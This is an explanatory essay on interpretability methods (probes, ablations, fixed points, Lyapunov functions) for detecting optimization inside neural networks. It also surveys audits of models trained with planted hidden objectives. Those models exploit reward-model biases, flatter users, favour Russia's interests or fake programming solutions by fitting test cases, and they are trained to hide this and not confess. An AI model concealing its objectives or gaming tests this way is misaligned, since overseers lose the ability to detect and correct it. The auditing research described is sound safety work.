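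## Can distributed optimization be detected from a network's internals?

Inspecting a slime mold would reveal neither a stored objective nor a list of scored routes. Behavioral tests can show that a system keeps reaching the same outcome, but they reveal little about the mechanism, so researchers also examine a neural network's activations and weights. A network might make a good choice by explicit search, by letting options compete until it settles on one, or by recalling a stored response. Several methods can help distinguish these mechanisms, but all of them can give misleading results.

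### Reading route length from a slime mold

In the earlier example, tubes of 2, 3 and 6 meters have equal conductivities that add up to 1. The pressure difference across them equals the average route length, weighted by flow, and falls from 3 to 2 as the network settles. A probe with access to the pressure would therefore recover this average exactly, and an investigator might conclude that the model stores its objective after all.

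Changing the pressure shows why that would be wrong. Relative to its conductivity, a tube of length L grows at a rate of Δ/L − 1, where Δ is the pressure difference. With Δ held at 12, the three tubes grow at rates of 5, 3 and 1. With Δ held at 1, all three shrink, the 2-meter tube most slowly. Reversing the pressure changes only the direction of the flow, and growth depends only on its size. No pressure difference favors the 6-meter tube over the shorter ones. A program that lists routes and scores them, however, would immediately pick the 6-meter route if someone reversed the sign of the scores.

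A more ordinary problem is that probes on trained networks can rely on activity that only correlates with what they are meant to detect. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that earlier probes on the Sokoban network had found a "predictive, not causal representation". The probes gave weight both to the channels that hold the plan and to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time.

Suppose channel A determines the next move and channel B is usually active when A is. A probe may predict the move best by reading both, because averaging two noisy signals reduces the noise. But an edit in the direction the probe reads will change B as much as A, and changing B doesn't affect the move. This may be why edits based on the probes worked less well than edits to the channels themselves.

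A probe can also work out a plan itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping their probes small. The smallest had only 160 weights, too few to compute much of a plan. The researchers' later edits to the plan were still the more important check.

### Removing parts and changing them

Ablation, or removing a part and measuring the effect, can show that a network depends on that part, but it works poorly when many parts contribute to the same function. Suppose 1,000 identical tubes connect two pieces of food. Removing any one of them raises the flow through each of the others by about 0.1%. An investigator who removed tubes one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, although together they carry all the flow. Removing several at once avoids this mistake, but there are 499,500 possible pairs alone.

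Intervening directly on activations is more informative because the investigator can predict a specific result. If a network scores its options and picks the best, swapping two scores should swap the choice. If the options compete, a small change to the activations should fade, while a large one may move the network into a different basin of attraction. The size of the change needed to move it shows how firmly the network has settled. If the network recalls a stored response, changing the activations that represent the situation should replace the whole response.

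Weights have an advantage over probes and ablations because they stay the same for every input, while the other two provide evidence only about the inputs researchers tried. The extension kernels in the Sokoban network, for example, are present on every board, including untested ones. Researchers still need to check whether the kernels have the expected effect on a new board, since activations elsewhere can cancel it.

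The table gives the pattern each process should produce. A dagger (†) marks an inference from how the process works. The other entries describe results from the Sokoban network.

| What investigators examine | Explicit search | Competition that settles | Stored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Several candidates, each with a score† | Directions attached to squares, with no score for a route's length | A recognized situation and one response† |
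| Ablation | Without the scores, the candidates remain but the choice becomes arbitrary† | Without the inhibiting weights, rival routes stay active together | Failures only in the situations that the missing part covered† |
| Intervention | Swapping two scores swaps the choice† | A large enough head start lets a longer route win | A different recognized situation brings a different complete response† |
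| Weights | One comparison procedure that serves many options† | Local update rules and mutual inhibition | Separate links from situations to responses† |
| Activations over time | Options receive scores before one takes over† | Several routes grow at once until one suppresses the rest | One response appears with no rivals† |
| Two nearly equal options | No delay if the scores are exact† | Both stay active for longer† | No delay† |

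The last row needs a qualification, because a quick decision between similar options is only weak evidence of explicit search. In the flow model, shrinking an already small difference between two lengths a hundredfold makes the model take about a hundred times as long to settle. Competition with strong positive feedback is much less sensitive to the size of the difference. If every step triples the gap between two activations, a gap of 0.1 grows to 0.9 in two steps, and a gap of 0.001 takes just over six. In the Sokoban network, one of two equally good routes disappeared within two steps.

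A large network could also combine all three processes. It might recall a few stored plans, let them compete, and score only the two that remain.

### Where a recurrent network comes to rest

If a recurrent network settles, researchers can look for the states in which it stops. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the standard method to David Sussillo and Omri Barak. Let h be the network's state, meaning all the activations it carries from one step to the next, and let F(h) be the state one step later. Researchers look for states that minimize

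q = ½‖F(h) − h‖²,

which is half the squared distance the network moves in one step. At a fixed point, q is zero and the state no longer changes. At a slow point, q is very small. The search for these points uses gradient descent, but it adjusts the state and leaves the weights alone.

The search for fixed points has to start from states like those the network reaches in use, because a network may have fixed points that it never comes near in practice. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started from 10,000 states that the networks had passed through while classifying text.

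Researchers then use a linear approximation to work out whether small displacements from each point grow or shrink. If displacements in every direction clearly do one or the other, the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the approximation behaves qualitatively like the full network near the point. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the theorem as theoretical support for the method.

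For example, the flow model with tubes of lengths 1 and 2 has two fixed points, one with only the short tube and one with only the long tube. Near the first, every small displacement shrinks, so the network returns to that point. Near the second, an error in the total conductivity shrinks, but a trace of conductivity in the short tube grows. The second point is therefore a saddle, which attracts in some directions and repels in others. Someone who didn't know the tube lengths could predict from these two points that the network will end up with only the short tube.

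If both tubes have the same length, every way of dividing a total conductivity of 1 between them is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line. If the lengths are 1 and 1.02, the network moves slowly along that line. When its conductivity is evenly divided, it shifts about 0.5% of the total per unit of time, compared with 17% for lengths of 1 and 2. Slow settling between nearly equal options would therefore appear inside a network as a line of points where its state changes slowly.

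The same pattern can also appear when a network uses the line as a memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) studied networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative, and found such a line in several designs trained on several datasets. Positive and negative words move the state in opposite directions along the line, and the state then stays roughly where it is. To distinguish an undecided competition from a memory, researchers could stop the input and see whether the state drifts toward one end.

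*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) examined networks that sort users' requests into seven types and found a group of saddles in every network. A saddle can lie on the boundary between two basins, where a small push determines which basin the state ends up in, so it is a good place to look for competition.

Fixed points also seem to be more consistent than weights across networks that learn the same task. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, such networks can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, so investigators could train several copies of a network and look for the arrangement they share.

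The method works best when the input stays constant and the network applies the same function repeatedly. Most language models meet neither condition, because each transformer layer has its own weights and each new token changes the input. Models that repeat a block of layers would be easier to study this way.

Even a complete map of a network's fixed points doesn't show whether the network compares options. The Bellman–Ford method, in which each junction scores its links and keeps the best one, also converges to a fixed point.

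### Looking for a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function would identify a quantity that falls as a network approaches a fixed point, the state where it stops changing. For the Sokoban network, investigators might start by testing the number of squares at which two directions are strongly active, or the number of boxes without a complete route. They would keep the board unchanged while the network computes, because moving a box could itself raise either number.

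The next step is to check that the candidate falls along many trajectories from varied starting states. In the flow model with tubes of lengths 1 and 2, one candidate is the total material, the sum of length times conductivity. It falls from 1.5 to 1 if both conductivities start at 0.5, but rises from 0.15 to 1 if both start at 0.05. An investigator who tried only thick networks would accept this candidate even though it fails for thin ones. As with behavioral tests, even thousands of successful runs could miss a rare exception.

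The last step is to perturb the network. Investigators could push it into a state where the candidate is higher and see whether the candidate falls again. They could also weaken the mechanism they think is responsible. If they remove the inhibition between two directions and the number of conflicts still falls as before, they have misunderstood the mechanism.

Computers can help find candidate Lyapunov functions. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a small network to represent the function while a second program searched for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. They added each counterexample to the training data. When the second program could prove that no counterexamples remained in the chosen region, the candidate was a Lyapunov function there. They applied the method to control problems such as balancing a pendulum.

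Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) instead trained a transformer to guess a formula from a system's equations. They created training examples by choosing a function first and then constructing equations under which it decreases.

These successes involved systems with few variables and short equations. The Sokoban network carries more than 6,000 activations from step to step, so a proof covering all its possible states would be much harder. Finding a candidate that passes many tests is a more realistic goal.

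### Why a success would leave many objectives

As in the slime mold model, finding one Lyapunov function would not identify the network's objective, because there are always others. For example, the number of steps left until the network comes close enough to its resting state falls by one at every step, whatever the network computes.

New functions can also be made easily from old ones. In Bonifaci and colleagues' list for parallel tubes, one quantity is the product of two others. Near a stable fixed point, there are even more functions to choose from. Suppose two activations, a and b, both halve at every step. Then a² + 100b² falls by three quarters each time, and so does 100a² + b². The network seems to be mainly reducing b if we use the first formula, and mainly reducing a if we use the second.

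Investigators can narrow the choice of objective by preferring simple functions and specifying them before the test. For safety, it may be enough to choose a worrying quantity, such as how much of a plan depends on permissions the user didn't grant, and check whether it reliably rises as the network settles. A reliable rise is a reason for concern even if many other quantities rise too and the true objective remains unknown.

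### Objectives that researchers planted

Researchers don't know the full set of objectives of any language model, so they test their detection tools on models with objectives they planted. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit mistakes in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

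Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how a model was trained to hide its biases in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide what it was doing.

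Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. These included flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method.

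An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the network's internals. That tool used another model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

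Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession. One tool, which changed a model's activations to make its answers more honest, produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

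The agents also missed good evidence. One model faked programming solutions by writing answers to fit the test cases, and one tool found features in it connected with the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and didn't ask about the test cases. The low success rate is therefore partly due to the agents, and stronger ones might get more out of the same tools.

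These audits probably test an easier problem than finding distributed optimization. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of training changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, and that a behavior that emerged more diffusely could be harder to find. The model with the reward-model biases was also trained on a description of its objective, so its activations contained a concept that a tool could detect, whereas a slime mold has nothing comparable.

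### Turning activations into text

The newest tools describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to turn an activation into a short text, and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation. After training, the pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

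The researchers returned to the couplet about a carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The text generated from the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in that text, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations along the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the text reflected something that influences the model, though the edits were far from precise.

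They also gave the tool to agents auditing the model with the hidden objective. Earlier agents had succeeded with a feature-finding tool only if the tool's training data included the invented Oxford documents, so it might have been little more than a way to search those documents. With the new tool, which turns activations into text, agents could find the objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read a description of the model's activations that mentioned known biases in reward models.

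This is better but imperfect evidence that the information came from inside the network. The model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the same documents. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions of a layer about two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

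The descriptions are usually right about the general topic but often wrong about details, such as which king a history text mentions. Statements that recur across neighboring tokens are more reliable. Statements about what a model believes or intends are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

The descriptions can also be incomplete. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the researchers found signs of this suspicion less often in the descriptions than in the model's writing. They had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, so they could easily have missed the relevant ones.

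A deeper limitation for detecting distributed optimization is that each description covers only a single activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer holds for one token. Similarly, a perfect description of one tube in a slime mold would include its width and flow, and perhaps that it is getting wider, but not the shortest path. Investigators would have to combine many such descriptions and work out what the parts do together.

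### The state of the tools in late 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such complete explanations have proven difficult, and that the team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team has found that turning internal activity into text is tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

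The change is partly due to urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

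Cammarata is less cautious about full explanations, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network made sense, but in a network of the same size with an improved design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will fire.

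If these results hold up, they will make a network's local rules much easier to read. Working out what those rules achieve together could still be the harder part, as with the slime mold's tube rule.
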